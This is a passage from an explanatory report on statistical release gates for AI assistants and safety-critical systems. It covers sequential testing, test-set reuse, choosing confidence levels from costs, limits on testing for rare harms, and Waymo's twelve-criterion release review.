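Retesting can also mean adding cases to a test that is going badly. The earlier plans allowed zero failures in 299 cases, one in 473, two in 628 or three in 773. A developer who checks at all four points and releases the assistant the first time it passes has a false release rate of 10.7 percent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by which an assistant exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually if the developer can keep checking indefinitely at an unadjusted level.

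A *group-sequential test* plans the checks in advance and uses part of the error budget at each. For example, the developer could release the assistant if the first 368 cases are all clean, which uses about 2.5 of the 5 percentage points in the budget. If there is exactly one failure in those cases, the test continues to 497 cases, and the assistant passes if there are no more failures. The total false release rate is 4.99 percent. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent passes about 92 percent of the time, the same as in the fixed 473-case test, and 69 percent of the time it needs only 368 cases.

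Clinical trials use standard schedules for repeated checks. With five equally spaced checks, Pocock's method requires a two-sided p-value below about 0.016 each time, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. The O'Brien-Fleming method is very strict early on and requires a p-value below about 0.04 at the last check. If the timing of the checks may change, a spending function sets how much of α the test can use by the time a fraction t of the data has arrived. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the Pocock-type function as α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t). With α set at 5 percent, this function lets the test use 3.1 percentage points by the halfway point, compared with about 0.6 for the O'Brien-Fleming type.

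Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to records of 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping once the 95 percent interval narrowed to plus or minus 2.5 points cut the evaluation cost by 80 percent. Another of their rules stops the test once a score is confidently above or below a threshold, as a release gate requires. However, the method relies on a normal approximation, which works badly when failures are rare.

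Some tests remain valid no matter how often the developer checks the results or why they stop testing. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe them as bets. For the 1 percent criterion, a bettor starts with $1 and bets that the assistant's failure rate is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent. Each clean answer multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1 percent or more, the bettor gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A gate that releases the assistant at $20 therefore has a false release rate of at most 5 percent.

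Reaching $20 takes 332 clean answers, or 587 answers if one is a failure. An assistant that fails 0.1 percent of the time needs about 445 answers on average. The developer has to choose the 0.1 percent figure before testing, but a poor choice only reduces the chance of passing. For instance, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has only about a 50 percent chance of ever reaching $20. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) offers a way to convert any fixed-size test into one of this kind.

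Each new version starts again from $1 and counts as a new attempt. To cover ten versions, the developer has to raise the target to $200, which takes 586 clean answers to reach.

### Keeping a test set secret

A developer can tune freely on one set of prompts, choose a single version and test only that version on a second set not used in development. The final test then needs no correction for the number of versions tried, so 299 clean cases per criterion are enough. Testing is harder after a hold, when the developer wants to fix the assistant and try again.

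Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that analysts can safely reuse a held-back set many times if they limit what they learn from it. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, returns only the decision. If the gate stops at its first release, a developer making a tenth attempt has seen only nine holds, so the tenth version can depend on the test prompts only through those nine decisions. Dividing α by ten is therefore enough to correct for ten attempts. One secret set of 528 prompts per criterion can serve for all ten, whereas ten fresh sets would take 5,280 prompts.

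Giving developers more detailed feedback requires more test cases. If the gate also reports which of the ten criteria the assistant failed, there are 1,023 possible reports after the first hold, and the developer might submit a different second version for each. Covering every possibility for two attempts takes 988 clean cases per criterion, compared with 368 if the developer learns only that the release was held. Once developers have seen the failed prompts, they should move those prompts to the tuning set.

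The count grows faster when a system keeps changing after approval, because each approved version can lead to different later versions. REUSE divides its error budget over all possible sequences of decisions. Sun and colleagues tested it on an AI model that proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, with one test set of 2,000 cases. Over 30 runs, always accepting the best scorer led to 75 false promotions out of about 390. REUSE made none and improved accuracy by 7.0 percentage points, about as much as the best alternative. An equal Bonferroni split also made none but improved accuracy by only 2.4 points, because it allows much less error than REUSE in the early rounds, when large gains are available. Since both methods avoided false promotions, the experiment does not show that correcting for possible sequences of decisions was necessary in practice.

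*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar method less strict for medical software. When an update is approved, its share of the error allowance passes to later tests. The paper also uses the similarity between successive versions, since similar versions tend to make the same errors.

Reusing a test set often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that hundreds of published results used the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, yet the best models also did well on newly collected images. Small test sets are riskier. In *TAME* (2026), Hamm and Zhang had a language model rewrite a prompt for 100 rounds, with only ten test questions per category. The test overstated the improvement by 6.8 percentage points when the model could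 see the questions and by 4.6 points when it could not. With 40 questions per category, the overstatement was about 1 point in both cases.

### Certifying a choice among release rules

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned these corrections into a general method for choosing an AI model's settings, such as how sure a detector must be before it reports an object. The developer lists the possible settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its error rate is too high. A procedure such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing limits the chance of approving any bad setting. Because this limit covers all the settings at once, the developer may then choose any approved setting, even using the same data. If each setting has to meet several criteria, Berger's theorem lets the developer use the largest of its p-values and correct only for the number of settings.

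*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies this approach to deciding which AI answers can go out without human review. One model writes an answer, and a second scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The first answer to reach the minimum score goes out, and if none does within the round limit, a human expert takes over. Three minimum scores and ten round limits give 30 rules. The aim is 90 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the released answers are wrong.

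The pilot assigns each task one of the three minimum scores at random and runs it until an answer reaches that score. An expert then marks the answer. One mark can count toward several rules, since an answer that passes in round three counts for every round limit from three to ten. The pilot ends after a fixed number of marks, so nobody can stop it when the results happen to look good. The method computes an exact binomial p-value for each rule and uses a weighted form of Holm's procedure to limit the chance of approving any bad rule to 10 percent. It then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers.

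Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of live experts. They ran 30 pilots at each size, and the method approved a rule in only three of the pilots with 1,000 marks and in 29 of those with 5,000. The chosen rule requires a perfect score within ten rounds. On 1,000 separate questions, it released 250 answers (25 percent), of which three (1.2 percent) were wrong. The exact 95 percent upper bound on that error rate is about 3.1 percent. Simpler rules, which required several high scores in a row, either released at least 77 percent of answers and exceeded the 5 percent limit, or released at most 1.3 percent.

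On a harder set of questions, the same rule had an error rate of only 1.5 percent, but 800 marks were never enough to approve it. Its initial share of the error allowance is one ninth of 10 percent, so it needs at least 88 error-free marked answers. Most of the 800 marks went to the two lower minimum scores, which release far more answers. With a 10 percent error limit, 43 error-free marked answers are enough, and the method approved the rule in 22 of 30 pilots.

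### A year of releases

Suppose a developer submits a new version every two weeks, or 26 a year. The developer could limit the false release rate to 5 percent for each version, or limit the chance of any false release during the year to 5 percent. The second option allows a false release rate of about 0.19 percent for each version. In the worst-case rows below, all 26 versions are exactly at the limit on one criterion and the tests are independent.

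| | 5% per release | 5% per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false releases a year, worst case | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one, worst case | 74% | 5% |
| Clean cases per criterion | 299 | 623 |
| Cases per criterion if some failures are allowed | 773 (three allowed) | About 1,550 (five allowed) |
| Chance that an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate on every criterion passes all ten | 92% | 95% |

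The yearly limit takes about twice as many cases. Whether the extra cases are worthwhile depends on how often the developer submits bad versions. If only two of the 26 versions are bad, the 5 percent limit per release keeps the expected number of false releases to 0.1 or less.

The shares need not be equal. Two major upgrades could have a limit of 1 percent each and 24 minor updates 0.125 percent each, for the same total of 5 percent. A budget that has to last forever eventually leaves almost nothing for new tests. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window.

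### Evidence from an earlier version

Comparing each version only with the one before allows small losses to add up, which drug regulators call bio-creep. If each release is allowed a failure rate 0.2 percentage points higher than the last, ten releases can raise the rate from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. Holding every release to a fixed threshold of 1 percent prevents this.

Hamm and Zhang found that a loss in one category can also be temporary and easy to miss. In 13 of 30 runs where a language model rewrote a prompt without a check on each category, the score on one category at some point fell by more than 20 percentage points while the average score rose. None of the final prompts still showed the loss. Comparing every category with its starting level or its best level so far prevented such losses in all 30 runs. In longer simulations where improving one skill often harmed another, 20 to 58 percent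 of runs still lost a category when the check used only the current version for comparison.

An earlier result can reduce the testing a new version needs if the developer can bound how much has changed. Suppose the old version passed 736 cases without a failure, which gives 97.5 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.5 percent. The developer adds a filter, and an automatic comparison on a very large sample shows that it changes fewer than 5 percent of replies. If people grade 36 randomly chosen changed replies and find no failures, they can be 97.5 percent confident that under 10 percent of changed replies fail. The filter then adds at most 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percentage points, to the failure rate. Each of the two confidence statements allows a 2.5 percent chance of error, so together they give 95 percent confidence that the new rate is at most 1 percent.

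This uses up the whole margin, so the next change needs a full test. The method also saves little for a retrained model, which may word nearly every reply differently. If the old bound was false, every version that relies on it inherits the error.

Old results also become less useful when users change what they ask. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that error control across a series of updates can fail if the data distribution changes. The developer therefore needs new prompts from time to time, but collecting them does not reset the year's error budget.

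## Choosing the confidence level

Every gate so far has allowed a false release rate of about 5 percent, whether per test, per release or per year. There is no mathematical reason to prefer that figure. A developer can use statistics to calculate how many cases a given level requires, but has to look outside statistics for a reason to choose that level.

### Where 95 percent comes from

The figure goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher and his 1925 handbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. Chance alone produces a deviation of more than two standard deviations, in either direction, about 5 percent of the time. Cowles and Davis, who looked for the origin of the rule, quote Fisher's reason for choosing this cutoff: "It is convenient to take this point as a limit". A year later, Fisher acknowledged that researchers might use other levels. UW Information School's *Documents that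 Changed the World* (2016) calls the choice "surprisingly offhand".

In 1885, the economist Francis Edgeworth used a stricter limit than Fisher's, about 2.8 standard deviations, which results exceed by chance about 0.5 percent of the time, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*. Later textbooks kept Fisher's level without claiming much for it. One, quoted in the trade magazine PharmTech, calls the 5 and 1 percent levels "simply a working convention".

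Fisher's 5 percent covers deviations in both directions, but only one direction matters for a release gate. A one-sided 95 percent bound lies 1.64 standard deviations from the estimate, so it is weaker than Fisher's rule, which uses 1.96. The one-sided 2.5 percent rate in the IDx-DR trial is closer to Fisher's rule. Two organisations that both say they test at 5 percent may therefore allow false release rates that differ by a factor of two.

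AI certification also follows the 0.05 convention. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes how the Austrian certification company TÜV Austria audits AI models. The auditors base the minimum performance on the risk of the application, but the white paper's only comment on the error rate is that it is "typically set to 0.05".

### The level and the threshold

A confidence level means little without its threshold, because the same test results support a different threshold at each confidence level. If an assistant answers 299 questions without a failure, the developer can state that its failure rate is at most 0.77 percent with 90 percent confidence, 1 percent with 95 percent confidence or 1.5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

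A test at a higher confidence level can therefore be easier to pass. Showing a failure rate below 2 percent at 99 percent confidence takes 228 cases with no failures, while showing one below 0.5 percent at 90 percent confidence takes 460.

Once the threshold and the data are fixed, the confidence level can determine whether a system passes. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a classifier must be more than 90 percent accurate and gets 94 of 100 test cases right. It fails at 95 percent confidence but would have passed at 88 percent. With 188 of 200 right, which is the same accuracy, it passes at 95 percent confidence but would fail at 99 percent.

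### A level based on costs

A developer can derive the level from the cost of each mistake. Suppose releasing a sound assistant gains B compared with holding it, and releasing a bad one loses L. If the posterior probability that the assistant is sound is p, a release is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and a hold is worth nothing. The developer should release if

p > L / (L + B).

A 95 percent confidence requirement is appropriate when the loss is 19 times the gain. The table lists the required confidence for other ratios. For each ratio, it also lists the number of clean cases needed for one criterion with a 1 percent threshold and a flat prior, and the guard band width needed for a measurement with normal errors.

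| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Posterior probability needed | Clean cases | Guard band, in standard uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 68 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 160 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 95% | 298 | 1.64 |
| 99 | 99% | 458 | 2.33 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 687 | 3.09 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 1,374 | 4.75 |

The OIML guide leaves the width of a guard band to business or policy, and this rule is one way to choose it. The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what balance of harm and benefit would justify a given confidence level. In the guide's example, a police officer wants a 99.9 percent probability that a driver was speeding, which makes sense if the harm of fining an innocent driver is about 999 times the benefit of fining a guilty one.

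The rule applies to the posterior probability, not the confidence level. The earlier gate passes 5 percent of bad candidates and 90 percent of good ones, and the loss from releasing a bad candidate is 19 times B, the gain from releasing a good one. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are bad, the gate releases 810 good ones and 5 bad ones, for a net gain of 810 − 5 × 19 = 715 times B. If 900 are bad, it releases 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, for a net loss of 765 times B.

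The confidence level is 95 percent in both cases. In the first pool, even a gate with a false release rate of 42 percent would gain more than it lost. In the second, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.5 percent to break even, while still passing 90 percent of the good candidates. With this gate and these costs, the developer breaks even at a false release rate of 5 percent when about half the candidates are bad.

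### When the loss is catastrophic or unknown

In the last row of the table, a bad release would do a million times more harm than a sound one would do good, yet in theory only 1,374 clean cases are needed. In practice, doubt about the grader and the prompts will almost always be far larger than one in a million, and more test cases cannot remove it.

The formula also treats all bad assistants as equally bad. As with doubt about a safety argument, most of the expected harm may come from the 5 percent chance that the developer is wrong, and the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how bad that error would be.

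For many AI harms, nobody can estimate L very precisely. If L is between 19 and 190 times the gain, the required probability is between 95 and 99.5 percent. The developer may also receive most of the gain while other people bear most of the loss, and a developer who counts only its own losses will then choose too low a level. The formula still shows what a chosen level implies. A company that accepts 95 percent for a catastrophic risk is acting as if the catastrophe were only 19 times as bad as the release is good.

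### Levels in the nuclear industry and medicine

US nuclear rules require a "high probability" that a reactor would stay within certain limits, such as a maximum fuel-cladding temperature, after losing cooling water. In Regulatory Guide 1.157, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts 95 percent as high enough, "primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice". The NRC uses the same level for small pipe breaks as for large ones, although small breaks are more likely, because it considers operators and equipment far more important than calculation errors in small-break accidents. An analyst using the cost-based rule would need to estimate the losses from each kind of break.

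Under the guide, the analyst also may not have to calculate separate probabilities for the other limits if meeting the temperature limit at the 95 percent level implies that the reactor is at least as likely to meet them.

Nuclear engineers use a "95/95" criterion for safety instruments, which requires 95 percent confidence that a given range covers 95 percent of an instrument's random errors. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses the 2018 version of an industry standard, which was the first version to require this for individual errors.

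In a 95/95 limit, the first number is the threshold, here the 95th percentile, and the second is the confidence level. If errors are dangerous in one direction only, the largest of 59 independent measurements is a 95/95 limit, because the chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. Likewise, finding no failures in 59 independent cases shows with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. The assistant's criterion of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence would be "99/95" in this notation.

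When there are too few data for a 95/95 estimate, engineers following the standard choose a bounding value, document its basis and treat it as a 95/95 term. A term labelled 95/95 can therefore be based on judgement rather than a statistical estimate.

In medicine, the IDx-DR trial allowed a false rejection rate of up to 15 percent on each test but a false release rate of only 2.5 percent.

### Harms too rare to test for

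Showing at 95 percent confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent increases this to 4.6 million. Keeping it at 95 percent but lowering the threshold to one in 10 million increases it to 30 million, so for rare harms the threshold affects the number of trials much more than the confidence level does.

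Three million trials may be feasible for a chatbot. OpenAI's deployment simulation study drew on about 1.3 million conversations. But with that many trials, the grader has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, people have to check about 300 replies. If it misses half of the harmful replies, three million clean trials support a limit of only two in a million.

Physical systems are much harder to test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show this with 95 percent confidence, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about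 a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

A Bayesian calculation gives similar results unless the assessor starts with strong beliefs. With a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 clean hours and a 0.1 percent chance of another million.

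A developer's past successes give only limited confidence in a new system. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That probability is 90 percent after eight successes and 95 percent after 18. The formula assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

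Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones appear first. In one military-style command and control system, raising the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units took nearly 12 times as much total testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini describe two responses to the problem. Aviation regulators keep the one-in-a-billion requirement but certify software on good development practice, which does not show that the software meets it. British nuclear guidelines instead assumed that safety-critical software could never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so engineers had to add separate safety mechanisms to reach the level the plant needed. About 30,000 demands without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000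 at 95 percent confidence.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that their 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit on what anyone can claim about software, although many people had cited it for one. The limit applies to a claim together with the confidence in it, and it depends on the system and the available evidence. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt had shifted from the number of trials to the test equipment and the method of judging whether output is correct. If the evidence still falls short, a regulator can set a less strict requirement for a system's early operation. Littlewood and Strigini would treat that openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

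### Using evidence from before the test

Some researchers reply that road or operational testing does not have to supply all the evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers driverless cars. US human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. According to a RAND study, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

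Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of a prior distribution. The assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets a demanding engineering goal ε, here a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. With no deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit p that the car has to beat. Clean miles raise the odds that the car meets its goal by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n), where n is the number of miles. Reaching odds of 19 to 1, or 95 percent, takes

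n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

A prior confidence of 90 percent reduces the requirement to 69 million miles, and a prior of 10 percent raises it to 476 million. By the same formula, a prior of 50 percent requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and a prior of 95 percent requires none.

The 95 percent here is a posterior probability, not a confidence level. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the shorter test has a false release rate of about 47 percent when used as a gate. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the 90 percent prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, on simulation, and on the record of similar systems. The formula for a record of successes gives the length that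 record would need if it were the only support for the 90 percent belief.

A strong prior can also increase the amount of testing needed after a poor result. In one example, 43 people die and the company wants to show a rate below 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles. The conservative method with 90 percent prior confidence requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 to 6.4 billion for the other methods.

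An updated version may also need more test driving than the original. Suppose the first version has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no worse, the second version needs no further driving. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure is so high because the belief that the first version met its goal no longer applies directly to the second, and a 20 percent doubt about the update is too large to ignore.

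Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that even cautious calculations can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions when the data lack detail. They study a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned move. Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger.

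They also describe earlier work on releasing cars in stages, in which safe operation on a small scale supports each expansion. For an AI assistant, a small first release reduces L and so lowers the required probability. Starting small helps much less if a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Deciding now or paying for more evidence

A developer who has not reached the required probability can hold the release or gather more evidence. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, compared deciding at once with first obtaining the missing measurement in two public data collections, Tox21 for toxic chemicals and JARVIS for materials. Their cautious rule allowed an immediate decision only when every earlier case with similar results had the same answer. They used the extra measurement for all other cases.

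| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the compound trigger a particular stress response in cells? | Is the material's band gap above 1 electronvolt? |
| Evidence already available | Seven other laboratory tests | Predicted formation energy |
| False decisions when deciding everything at once | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Cases the cautious rule decided at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| False decisions after measuring the rest | 0.027% | 0.128% |
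| Highest price worth paying per measurement, as a share of the cost of one false decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The break-even price in the last row is the number of false decisions avoided divided by the number of measurements. In JARVIS, about 2,700 measurements avoided 562 false decisions on average. Both break-even prices are close to the error rate of deciding immediately, because the rule sent nearly every case for measurement and the calculation treated the measurement as always right. If false positives and false negatives have different costs, the developer multiplies the number of each avoided by its cost before dividing.

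Dividing the averages in the table suggests that about 4 percent of the cautious rule's few immediate decisions in Tox21 were wrong, compared with 1.19 percent for deciding everything at once. The rule required at least 50 matching compounds with the same answer, which at 95 percent confidence rules out only disagreement rates above 5.8 percent. It also tends to favour small groups, where exceptions may not have appeared yet, because a large group with a 1 percent exception rate will almost never be unanimous.

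The kind of evidence can matter more than the amount. In another experiment on 187 materials, Mansouri and Arai had a choice of two measurements to add. Adding a second calculation of the band gap settled 72 percent of the test cases, with false decisions on 0.54 percent of all cases. Adding a measurement similar to the formation energy they already had settled 15.1 percent, with false decisions on 3.69 percent of all cases. Similarly, an AI developer with thousands of machine-graded answers may learn more from a few hundred human-graded answers than from thousands more graded by the same machine.

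The cost-based rule also gives the most a developer should pay to test the ten-criterion assistant. Suppose a bad release again loses 19 times what a sound one gains. An assistant with a 0.1 percent failure rate on every criterion passes the 773-case tests 92 percent of the time, and a bad one passes at most 5 percent of the time. The table shows the maximum payment, including the cost of delay, if every sound assistant has that 0.1 percent failure rate and every bad one passes 5 percent of the time.

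| Probability that the assistant is sound, before the tests | Best choice without them | Value of the tests, as a share of B | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hold | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | Hold | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | Either | 83% | 95% |
| 98% | Release | 28% | 38% |
| 99.9% | Release | 0% | 2% |

The tests are most useful to a developer whose confidence before testing is close to the required 95 percent. For a developer starting at 50 percent, a pass raises the probability only to 94.8 percent, which is just too low for a release, so the developer would need a stronger test. For a developer starting at 99.9 percent, a fail lowers it only to 98.8 percent, and the rule would still favour releasing the assistant. A developer who would hold the release after a failed test was therefore less than 99.9 percent confident before the test.

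## How Waymo combines twelve release criteria

The cost-based rule needs a probability that the system is sound. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, releases new versions of its driving system without calculating one. Its staff evaluate twelve criteria and combine the results by judgement. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describe the process in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). Waymo calls the paper the most detailed account any driverless-car company has published of its own safety processes.

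According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company reviews its system before any major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new kind of service area or a new vehicle. Waymo judges whether the system is free of "unreasonable risk", which is how industry standards and US regulators define safety. It considers the *residual risk*, meaning the risk left after all safeguards are in place.

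### What the criteria measure

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each of its requirements |
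| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How it responds to dangerous moves by other road users, compared with a reference driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | How often it stops improperly, gets stranded or slows down traffic |
| | Rules of the road | How well it obeys traffic law in test scenarios and in ordinary driving |
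| | Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | How it performs in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff still discover new ones |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug, judging each by the worst harm it could plausibly do |
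| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service catches new risks |

Several of these criteria assess the company's work more than the car's driving. The criteria also share evidence. For example, the review of vulnerable road users draws on notable events from all the other criteria, so simply adding up the twelve results would count some events more than once.

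### Two benchmarks for collisions

To assess predicted collision risk, analysts estimate the new version's collision rate at each level of severity, using collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service, along with simulations of how such events could have turned out. They compare the estimate with a human crash rate, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the new version is worse than earlier ones, how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter, and how many miles the fleet will drive.

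The average human crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. Collision avoidance testing can use a stricter benchmark, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. In each test scenario, another road user starts a conflict. The system does better than, as well as or worse than NIEON, depending on whether a collision happens and how likely it is to injure someone.

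Testers grade the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score. Within a group, good results can offset a bad one, as in a weighted score. The separate minimums keep a strong group from offsetting a weak one. Waymo can't easily calculate a crash rate for its sober, attentive reference driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

### From targets to a decision

Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before the review begins, which makes it harder to relax a target after seeing the results. Three levels of staff then take part:

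- Each evaluation method has an owner, who recommends targets, oversees the evaluation and writes a report on the new version.
- A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
- A safety board approves the targets and makes the final decision.

Separate staff write Waymo's safety case, which argues that the review process is sound, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* how Waymo constructs the case, but they do not present the case itself.

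No criterion formally outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator rarely makes the risk unreasonable on its own. A single event can still block a whole release or restrict cars already in service, and both have happened.

The board also decides how to release the new version. It can exclude driving conditions such as dense fog, introduce the version gradually across the fleet, cap total mileage, and divide the miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one.

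A mileage cap limits the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose a new version has injury crashes at the human rate of about 3.8 per million miles, instead of the 0.7 that Waymo's cars have averaged. It would have about four such crashes in its first million miles, but about 190 if it drove 50 million miles before anyone noticed.

The early miles are another test, though mainly for common events. By the rule of three, it takes about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that a version has a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers. Showing the same for serious-injury crashes takes about 14 million miles without one.

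### Combining the results by judgement

Favarò and colleagues call the final step a "qualitative aggregation" of residual risk. They say that a fully numerical total of risks from diverse sources is "not currently achievable". This is convincing for the twelve criteria as a whole, because collisions per million miles, the difficulty of a cyberattack and the share of bugs resolved have no common unit, so any total would depend heavily on arbitrary weights. The board can also use judgement to consider warning signs that don't fit a formula. Waymo often introduces a new criterion for information only, then adds it formally to the review once the method has matured.

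The argument is weaker for collisions alone. Waymo already predicts how often collisions of each severity will occur, so it could add up the expected harm and report an interval, as with the summed risks described earlier. A numerical rule can also work without a total, since an all-must-pass rule needs only a threshold and a sound test for each criterion. Waymo could apply such a rule to the criteria it can measure statistically and leave the rest to the board.

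The main drawback of using judgement is that outsiders can't check the decision. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They also state no confidence level for the decision as a whole, and it would be hard to calculate one for a board with this much discretion.

Berger's theorem would still limit false releases if the board used its discretion only to hold back versions that had met every target. The limit no longer holds if the board can approve a version that missed a target. For example, suppose a version is unacceptable on one criterion, has a 5 percent chance of passing that test and is certain to pass the others. If the board approves one in five versions that miss a single target, the chance of a false release is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 percent. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether, or how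 often, its board approves versions that miss a target.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas that Waymo's safety data page covers. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95 percent lower than that of human drivers.

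These figures imply about 183 injury crashes, of which three were serious or fatal. Exact 95 percent intervals from those counts give reductions of about 79 to 85 percent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious or fatal ones. The intervals do not cover errors in the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag deployed, for which Waymo makes no such correction, also fell by 82 percent.

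The 95 percent confidence level applies to each comparison separately. The page makes 23 comparisons of crash rates by severity and location, so on average about one of those intervals could be wrong. The reduction also varies widely by crash type. Rear-end injury crashes fell by 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police.

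Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a car would need to drive without a death to support such a comparison, but RAND used a national death rate, whereas Waymo compares its cars with drivers in the same areas. For now, evidence about deaths comes partly from simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

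The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets, but much weaker evidence that the release review catches bad versions. If nearly every version that Waymo's engineers submit is good, even a review that approved everything would produce a good record.

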